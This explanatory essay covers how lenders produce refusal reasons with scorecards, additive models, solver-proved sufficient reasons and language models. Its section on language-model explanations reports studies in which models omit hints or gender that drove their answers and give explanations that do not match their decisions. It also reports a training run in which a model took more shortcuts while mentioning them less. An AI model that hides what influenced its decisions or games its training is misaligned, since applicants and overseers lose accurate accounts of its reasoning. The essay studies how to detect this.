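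Sudjianto and Burakov caution that their calculation does not show that the lender chose appropriate references. It also does not determine which field to name when several belong to one group. A large share for card borrowing, for example, could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, so the lender still needs a rule for choosing a specific reason from the group.

A notice could then combine the two kinds of explanation by stating that the principal reasons were a short credit history and high card utilisation, and that the lender would have approved the application if utilisation had been low. The list of reasons serves the American duty of disclosure and helps to deter discrimination, because it does not leave out factors the applicant cannot change. The counterfactual serves the educational purpose and resembles the explanation that the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet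 Austria*. Both can help people find errors, but letting applicants test their own corrections, as Huang and Grote propose, would serve the European right to contest a decision more directly.

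## Interpretable models and explanations with proofs

A notice that combines principal reasons with a counterfactual still needs a method for picking the reasons. A lender can avoid approximation here by using a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, or by keeping a complex model and using a solver to prove that certain facts about the applicant were enough for the refusal.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

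Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, a lender could use the explanation to make decisions instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants cannot tell whether the explanation they received is wrong.

The loan model illustrates the first half of this argument. Suppose the lender gives applicants 2 points each for a short history and high utilisation and 1 point each for a delinquency and many inquiries, and refuses anyone with 5 points or more. This points system gives the same decision as the loan model for all sixteen kinds of applicant, so the lender could discard the original formula.

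It would lose some information by doing so. Someone with only a short history and high utilisation gets 4 points, while someone with only a delinquency and many inquiries gets 2. The loan model gives them default probabilities of 1.8% and 7.6% respectively, so the points rank them in the wrong order. A lender that also sets interest rates would still need the formula.

Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations meant to imitate the whole model. A counterfactual describes the model's output for one other case, so it can be exactly true without making the model unnecessary.

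Rudin also makes the practical argument that complexity often brings no benefit. COMPAS, the tool American courts use, requires more than 130 factors. A list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. With so many factors, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error if clerks enter 1% of the factors incorrectly.

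Rudin therefore considers a rule that would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Neither Regulation B nor the GDPR contains such a rule.

### How a scorecard gives reasons

Sudjianto and Burakov describe how lenders build a conventional scorecard. They sort each characteristic into categories, such as ranges of card utilisation, and calculate a "weight of evidence" for each category:

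weight of evidence = ln(share of defaulters in the category / share of non-defaulters in it)

For example, if 30% of defaulters and 10% of non-defaulters have high utilisation, the weight of evidence for high utilisation is ln 3, or 1.10. A logistic regression then multiplies the weights by coefficients that take account of the other characteristics to give the points. To find reasons, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each characteristic with a reference, as in the CFPB's example methods. Because the score has no joint effects, the lender never has to divide one between characteristics.

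On the scorecard above, history and utilisation earn the applicant the most points, as they would on any scorecard that made the same decisions. The lender refuses someone with a short history, high utilisation and many inquiries, but approves someone with a short history, a delinquency and many inquiries. Low utilisation must therefore earn more points than having no delinquency. Similar comparisons show that history and utilisation each earn more points than either of the other two factors.

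By contrast, the Shapley values of the original model, measured from a profile with no adverse factors, rank delinquency and inquiries first. So a lender could switch from the formula to the scorecard and change the reasons in its notices without changing any decisions. Both notices could be faithful, since each would describe the calculation the lender was using at the time.

The drawback of this simplicity is that a category always earns the same points. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that 85% utilisation has the same weight of evidence whether the applicant has a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year one with recent late payments. Points also cannot express some decision rules. Suppose a lender refused anyone with both H and U, or both D and Q, but approved people with only H and D or only U and Q. The two refused pairs would need more points in total than the two approved pairs, but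 both totals add up the same four factors, so they must be equal.

*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes software that chooses the points for a risk score by combining many one-question decision trees into a table of points that a person can add up. It reports that in many cases these scores perform only slightly worse than opaque tree-based models.

### Additive models and monotonic constraints

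An additive model replaces the scorecard's categories with a curve for each feature and adds up the values. The best-known type is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). As Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) explain in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, an EBM fits a small tree to one feature, then fits another tree to the next feature to correct the remaining error, and cycles through the features for up to about ten thousand rounds. All the trees for one feature add up to its curve. A lender can plot the curves and read off how much each feature contributed to an applicant's score.

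EBMs can also include terms for pairs of features. The loan model already has this form, with separate terms for delinquency and inquiries and a joint term for history and utilisation. But the joint term can be written in more than one way. The lender could present it as 4 points for having both factors, or as 2 points for each factor, minus 1, with an adjustment of +1 for people who have both or neither and −1 for people who have only one. The scores are identical, but the first version puts the pair at the top of the list of reasons, while the separate terms in the second put delinquency and inquiries there. So when factors interact, even a readable model leaves the choice of principal reasons open.

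Joint terms can also be hard to interpret. Schwartz and colleagues trained an EBM on data from Lending Club, an online lending platform. Its joint term for income and loan size suggested that people with high salaries and small loans were more likely to default than people with low salaries and large loans, although the separate curves for the two features looked sensible. Adding up to nine joint terms improved one measure of performance by at most 0.4%, so the lender could have left them out.

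In *BAM*, Koike (2026) objects that the joint terms in EBMs often have such irregular shapes that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike restricts each joint term to a simple bell shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without joint terms and nearly as accurate as additive models with unrestricted joint terms.

Lenders can also constrain more complex models to be monotonic. Software for models made of many decision trees does this by rejecting splits that would move the predicted risk in the wrong direction and limiting the values at the ends of the branches. Nair and colleagues argue that models without such constraints will not produce sensible reasons for refusals. The constraints prevent a notice from listing a feature that ought to count in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal, but they do not make a model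 with hundreds of trees readable.

### The cost in accuracy

Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Schwartz and colleagues trained three models on Lending Club loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later loans. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.665, XGBoost 0.669 and the EBM 0.674. The EBM was the most interpretable of the modern models and also the most accurate, although the researchers had not tuned the models extensively. An EBM with only 10 of the original features performed about as well as the full one.

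Results on the HELOC data are similar. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that a model with just two rules, each with three conditions, was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) objects that the two-rule model is unlikely to rank applicants well by risk, which is also the weakness of the points version of the loan model. The additive model in that paper had an AUC of about 0.80. An earlier paper on the additive model, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), suggests that simple models do so well here because each of the 23 features is meaningful by itself and most algorithms perform almost equally well on data of this kind.

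In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much monotonic constraints reduce a model's performance. He trained models with and without them on five datasets, using three popular software libraries. The table shows the average reduction in performance as a percentage of the unconstrained model's result. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

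| Dataset | Training records | Constrained features | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The constraints hardly reduced predictive performance on the two largest datasets. The loss was large for the Polish companies, where Koklev constrained most of the features and the predicted probabilities became much less accurate. The German figures are very uncertain because the test set had only 300 records.

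Some evidence favours complex models. A 2015 benchmark of 41 methods found that models combining many simpler ones raised AUC by 3 to 5 points, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Schwartz and colleagues cite research suggesting that machine learning could reduce the capital a bank must hold by 12.4% to 17%. But the benchmark is older than EBMs, so it is better evidence against plain scorecards than against modern additive models. The results favouring interpretable models come from public datasets with at most a few dozen original features, and a lender with several hundred might gain more from a complex model.

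### The case for complex models

Zest AI's white paper *Model Explainability* (2025) argues against interpretable models. The company sells machine-learning models to lenders, so it has a commercial interest in the question. The paper's strongest point is that lenders use software to compute refusal reasons even for simple models. A typical simple model still has a few dozen features, many of them ratios, and a large coefficient means little if applicants hardly differ on that feature, so reading the equation is not enough to find the reasons. This is true, but the software for a scorecard only has to compare points, whereas the software for a complex model has to estimate what the points would be.

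Zest AI also claims that interpretable models are almost always significantly less accurate, which leads to more defaults or to fewer loans for people who would have repaid. The results above contradict "almost always". The company adds that lenders using its models have often approved Black and Hispanic applicants at rates 40% higher than before, with no rise in default risk. That figure comes from the company's own work with lenders and compares its models with older ones, so it does not show that an EBM would have done worse.

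FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) estimates that about 20% of American adults, and almost 30% of Black and Hispanic consumers, have too little credit history to receive the most widely used credit scores. More accurate models and new kinds of data could help some of these people borrow. FinRegLab considers it unsettled whether lenders should constrain their models from the start or explain them afterwards.

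Zest AI tests the reasons it gives by replacing the values behind a stated reason with those of approved borrowers. If the score improves and the reason drops out of the top five, the company treats the reason as correct. In its example, removing an applicant's delinquencies lowers the predicted probability of default from 58% to 27%. This test can detect a reason that had no effect, but not one that mattered less than another. Clearing the loan applicant's delinquency lowers the probability from 82% to 18%, but the lender would still refuse the loan.

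### Proving that a reason is sufficient

The other way to avoid approximation works for complex models too. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, reviews methods that explain a decision by proving which of the applicant's features guarantee it. A set S of features is sufficient if

decision(x) = decision(v) for every x that agrees with v on all the features in S

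where v is the applicant. S is a sufficient reason if, in addition, removing any feature from it would break this guarantee.

To find one, the software starts with all the applicant's features fixed and tries to drop them one at a time. After each attempt, a solver checks whether any values of the dropped features could change the decision. A solver is a program that takes a set of logical or arithmetic conditions and either finds values that meet them or proves that there are none. If it finds values that change the decision, the software fixes that feature again. Otherwise the feature stays out.

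The table shows the procedure for the loan applicant. The lender refuses when the score is above −2.197.

| Factor to drop | Factors still fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (short history) | U, D, Q | −2.5 (approved) | Keep H |
| U (high utilisation) | H, D, Q | −2.5 (approved) | Keep U |
| D (delinquency) | H, U, Q | −1.5 (refused) | Drop D |
| Q (inquiries) | H, U | −4.0 (approved) | Keep Q |

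The result is {H, U, Q}. Trying to drop Q before D would give {H, U, D}, and there are no other sufficient reasons. In the points version, the applicant has 6 points and the lender refuses at 5, so the one spare point is enough to drop either delinquency or inquiries but nothing else.

Both sufficient reasons include history and utilisation. The Shapley notice named delinquency and inquiries, which would not guarantee a refusal, since someone with only those two factors gets the loan. Marques-Silva criticises popular explanation methods for this fault and gives the example of an explanation that fits both a refused loan application and an approved one.

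The procedure always drops a feature that the model ignores, so it cannot produce an invented reason. But the lender still has some choice over which reasons it gives. The set {H, U, Q} leaves out delinquency only because the software tried to drop it first, even though delinquency adds more to the score than inquiries do.

Proofs can also improve the explanations of interpretable models. Suppose a decision tree makes the same decisions as the loan model by checking first for delinquencies, then for inquiries if there are none, then history and utilisation. An applicant without a delinquency could follow the path "no delinquency, many inquiries, short history, high utilisation: refused". This path describes the tree's calculation correctly, but "no delinquency" would be an absurd reason for refusal, and the procedure above would drop it. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*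 (2022) addresses this problem, and Marques-Silva concludes that even interpretable models need explanations with proofs.

### The link with counterfactuals

Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals contain the same information in different forms. The decision cannot change if every feature in a sufficient reason stays the same, so a counterfactual must change at least one feature in every sufficient reason. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the smallest sets of features that meet this condition are exactly the counterfactuals without unnecessary changes, and that the same relationship holds in reverse.

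| Counterfactual | What it shares with {H, U, D} | What it shares with {H, U, Q} |
|---|---|---|
| {H} | H | H |
| {U} | U | U |
| {D, Q} | D | Q |

If the notice gives H, U and Q as a sufficient reason, the applicant knows that the loan will be refused unless at least one of them changes. The applicant can't conclude this from the Shapley notice, because lowering utilisation would secure the loan without changing either factor listed there.

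It also suggests naming as principal reasons the factors that appear in every sufficient reason. By the duality, these are the factors that would each reverse the decision if changed alone. This rule works for this applicant, but it can leave the notice empty. If either a short history or high utilisation were enough to add the 4 points, the sufficient reasons would be {H, D}, {H, Q}, {U, D} and {U, Q}, and no factor would appear in all of them.

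In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) combine the two kinds of explanation. They first find a smallest set of changes that reverses the decision, then apply the dropping procedure to the changed case to find out what else must stay the same. For an applicant with a short history, high utilisation, a delinquency and few inquiries, for example, clearing the delinquency would secure the loan only if the number of inquiries stayed low. A lender could include that condition in its advice, with a proof that no other condition is necessary.

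### What solvers can handle

Ignatiev and colleagues used a laptop to test their method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with up to 60 features each. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied additive models whose curves come from small neural networks. The table shows average results.

| Model | What the solver proved | Time | Features involved |
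|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 50 trees per class | Sufficient reason | 1.5 seconds | 9.0 |
| XGBoost, 50 trees per class | Counterfactual with conditions | 2.1 seconds | 2.0 changed, 8.2 kept the same |
| Neural network with 24 hidden neurons | Counterfactual with conditions | 0.3 seconds | 2.1 changed, 20.6 kept the same |
| Neural additive model, HELOC data | Smallest sufficient reason, for nearby cases only | 318 seconds | 5.6 |

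The median time to compute a sufficient reason from XGBoost was 0.27 seconds, so a lender could compute one for every refusal from a model of that size. For random forests, *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) translates the whole model into a logical form that makes later questions easier to answer. One version of its method translated forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of 19 datasets.

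The dropping procedure guarantees that no feature in the result is unnecessary, but a different set might be shorter. Finding the shortest set can take an exponential number of solver runs for an ordinary neural network, but it is much easier for an additive model. The software ranks the features by how far each could move the score towards the opposite decision, then frees as many of the weakest as it can. On the HELOC data, this produced reasons averaging 5.6 features, compared with 9.5 to 15.6 for the ordinary procedure, although it took longer. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that the task becomes much harder once the model includes joint terms, unless the interactions have a suitable structure.

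Bassan and colleagues also derived reasons without proofs, by evaluating each curve at 1,000 evenly spaced points, much as an analyst would when plotting it. These reasons were shorter, averaging 3.0 features, but only 25% of them were sufficient. An analyst who reads an additive model from its plots can therefore still give reasons that do not guarantee the decision.

None of these tests used nearly as many features as the complex models in the FinRegLab study, which had 652. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that the solvers do not yet work for the largest neural networks and have time limits and small numerical tolerances.

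### Long reasons and impossible inputs

A sufficient reason may be too long for a notice. Reasons for XGBoost averaged nine features, more than twice the four that the CFPB considers useful, and those for the small neural networks averaged almost twenty. Marques-Silva describes research on shorter reasons that hold with high probability instead of certainty. For the loan applicant, history and utilisation lead to refusal in three of the four combinations of the other factors. Delinquency and inquiries do so in only one of four, and every other pair in two of four. If the combinations are equally common, a notice with two reasons should name history and utilisation. With real applicants, the proportions would depend on who applies, as they do for the CFPB's second example method.

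Solvers also consider inputs that could never occur. Unless someone gives the solver the formula for card utilisation, it may change the utilisation without changing the balance or credit limit. It may then keep a feature in the reason only because of an applicant who could not exist. Excluding such cases can shorten the reason. For example, if everyone with a short history and high utilisation also had many inquiries, {H, U} would be sufficient.

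However, the lender has to be certain of the rules it gives the solver. An arithmetic identity always holds, but a pattern in past applications may not hold for the next applicant, and the proof would then no longer guarantee the decision.

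## Explanations written by language models

A lender still has to turn a formal reason such as {H, U, Q} into a letter that an applicant can read, and can now use a language model to do this. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text in response to written instructions. A lender could also have one read the application, make or recommend a decision, and state its reasons.

When a language model makes the decision, the reasons it writes may be plausible but not match what influenced its answer. When it only rewords reasons that another method has computed, someone can check the letter against the original list. The letter might still omit a reason, add one or reverse its direction. Any fault in the list will also appear in the letter. For example, even a perfect rewording of the loan applicant's two largest Shapley values, measured from a profile with no adverse factors,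 would leave out both decisive factors.

### Changing one fact at a time

A counterfactual test of stated reasons changes one fact in the case, observes whether the decision changes, and checks whether the reasons mention that fact. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

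Matton and colleagues turn this test into a score. The causal effect of a fact is the average, over its alternative values, of

D(answers to the changed case ‖ answers to the original case)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The implied effect is how often the explanations present the fact as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across the facts in a case, so 1 is perfect. A second language model lists the facts, writes the changed cases and identifies which facts each explanation cites. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers collected 50 responses to each question.

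| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each column covers only 30 questions, so the scores are very uncertain. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who relied on these explanations would review her vital signs instead of her mental status, which affected the answers more.

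Explanations can score low because they name the less important of several real reasons. Suppose a language model predicted default for the loan applicant with the same probabilities as the loan model. The causal effects would be 1.32 each for history and utilisation, 0.95 for delinquency and 0.72 for inquiries. All four effects are large, but explanations that always named history and utilisation would score 0.95, while those that always named delinquency and inquiries would score −0.95. Changing one fact at a time also cannot reveal that clearing delinquency and inquiries together would reverse the refusal.

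### Influences that the answer leaves out

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check that reasoning too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added misleading hints to questions and checked whether the models' reasoning acknowledged them. They found that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention the hints, and acknowledged some types as little as 25% of the time, according to Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

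Young extended this work to 12 openly available models and compared their reasoning with the answers users see. The hints included a professor's opinion and leaked information. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of these cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The share of cases where they appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

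These figures are approximate. Young searched for keywords such as "professor", and a model's output can mention a professor without stating that the professor's opinion influenced the answer. Some models might also have given the same wrong answer without the hint. The gap still matters for refusal notices, because an applicant would normally receive the answer without the reasoning.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning. During training, language about shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent, while signs of actual shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable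 run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant.

This was one small run, separate from any production model, and it did not involve decisions about people. Still, a lender could create a similar problem by training a language model not to mention race or sex in its reasoning, because the model might stop mentioning them while they still influenced its decisions.

### Predicting decisions from the stated reasons

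*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that tests with misleading hints become less useful as models improve, because better models are less likely to follow the hints. It instead measures whether explanations help an observer predict a model's other decisions. The study covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The cases in these pairs differ in at most two facts. Another language model, acting as the observer, sees the decision in the first case and predicts the second, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is

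gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, the gain would be 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some useful information about its behaviour.

Most of that information did not depend on the model explaining itself. Substituting an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer reduced the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. The reduction was consistent, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions.

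Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The legal duty applies to each notice, so an average gain does little for an applicant who receives such an explanation.

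### Lending and hiring decisions

Some studies look for similar omissions in the kinds of decisions that the law regulates. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions, using an automated search for factors that influenced the decisions but did not appear in the stated reasoning. The search found gender and race, which earlier researchers had identified by hand, as well as Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of the writing. These language-related factors could act as substitutes for national origin, which United States lenders may not hold against an applicant. If a lender's notice mentioned only income and debt, the applicant would not learn that such factors had influenced the decision.

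*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asked language models that classify financial data how each numerical feature affected their predictions, then compared the answers with SHAP values computed for the same models. On average, the two agreed only slightly more than 50% of the time. If the models only had to choose between a positive and a negative effect, guessing would have done almost as well. SHAP has its own weaknesses, so a single disagreement does not prove that the stated reason was false, but such low agreement is poor support for using these statements in a notice.

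### Counterfactuals about themselves

A language model could also explain its decision by stating what would have changed it. This claim is easier to test than a list of reasons, because one can make the change and run the model again. In 2024, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy tested several types of explanation this way. It found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation, and concluded that such explanations should not be trusted in general.

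*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a film review or a pair of sentences, edited the text as little as possible to reverse its classification, and then classified the edited version. Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. The models came from two older families, so stronger ones may well do better.

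Telling the models to identify the key evidence before editing made their explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but were less likely to reverse the classification.

A lender can check each counterfactual by running the changed application through the language model itself, but one run may not be enough. If the model would approve that application only 70% of the time, a single approval would make the advice look more reliable than it is.

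### Drafting notices from computed reasons

Language models seem much more reliable at explaining predictions when another method supplies the reasons. Geng, Liu and colleagues tested this on 39,239 Lending Club loans in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026). They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, and ranked the features by their contributions to each prediction. Three commercial language models almost always reproduced the top features when the prompt contained the ranking, but their answers generally agreed poorly with it when they had to infer it themselves. Worked examples in the prompt helped with the logistic regression but not consistently with XGBoost.

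Copying a ranking into a structured list is easier than writing a letter, which may also include whether each factor helped or hurt. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that combined SHAP and LIME values for a credit model and passed the four main factors to a language model. The prompt included each factor's direction and an instruction to write two or three sentences without numbers. In one case they audited, the language model wrote that three factors raised the applicant's risk, although the attributions showed that they lowered it.

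This is a single documented failure by a small model (2.7 billion parameters), so it does not show how often a current commercial model would make the same mistake. The attributions were also unstable. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important features but much less on their order, and income had a positive attribution for about as many applicants as it had a negative one. A language model could easily write the usual explanation, that low income raises risk, instead of reporting the attributions in the prompt.

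A letter can also state a true reason and still mislead. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The explanation correctly cited the assets but omitted the home. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, the housing authority would still refuse.

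An explanation passes Arunkumar V's test if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. For the loan applicant, an explanation that cited only delinquency would fail. Two others would pass: one that cited only utilisation, and one that cited both delinquency and inquiries, because clearing both would get the loan approved. The test therefore does not determine which reasons are principal.

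The leading commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time on refusals with several reasons, but the smallest models passed 23% to 70%. The leading models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. One fairly strong open model passed 97% of the time when it had access to the rules and 58% when it saw only the request and the decision. Three small models passed 95% of the time on average when Arunkumar V gave them the complete list of reasons.

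### What a deployer could offer as evidence

A language model's written reasons, however fluent, do not by themselves satisfy Regulation B's duty to describe accurately the factors actually considered, or the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied". When a lender asks a language model why it refused an applicant, the answer is another output of the model and may omit the fact that most influenced the decision.

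Regulation B's comments on scoring also assume that the lender knows which factors its system scored. A language model that reads an entire application has no fixed list of factors, and even the applicant's writing style may affect its decision. The safest solution is to use the language model only to extract facts from documents, such as the number of missed payments, and to have a scorecard make the decision from those facts. The lender could then compute the reasons from the scorecard, provided it also checked the extracted facts.

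If a language model drafts the notice, the lender could keep the computed reasons and check the letter against them. Pratama and Tseng conclude that careful prompts are not enough and that this check must happen after the model writes the text. Software could verify that the letter includes every required factor, adds none and correctly states the direction of each factor's effect, and substitute standard phrases if the letter fails. Since Regulation B accepts a short list of factors, the lender could also avoid errors of direction by sending only that list. The list must still leave out factors that counted in the applicant's favour, because those are not reasons for the refusal.

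Approval by a second language model would be weaker evidence. Arunkumar V asked three models to judge whether the reasons in each explanation were correct, and they gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two ratings. Explanations that failed the test received nearly the same ratings as those that passed. The strongest judge did very well when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, but a lender that has the decision rules can compute that answer exactly.

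A lender that lets a language model make decisions could offer records of counterfactual tests. It would need to keep the exact model version, instructions and application, then run the model many times on altered versions of the application. The tests should cover both the stated reasons and facts they omit, including protected characteristics and likely substitutes for them. With only the four factors in the loan example, testing each of the sixteen combinations 50 times would take 800 runs. A real application contains far too many facts to test every combination, so the lender could miss some joint effects. If the tests showed that an unstated fact had reversed the decision, the lender would have to correct the notice. It would also have to correct the decision if the law forbids using that fact.
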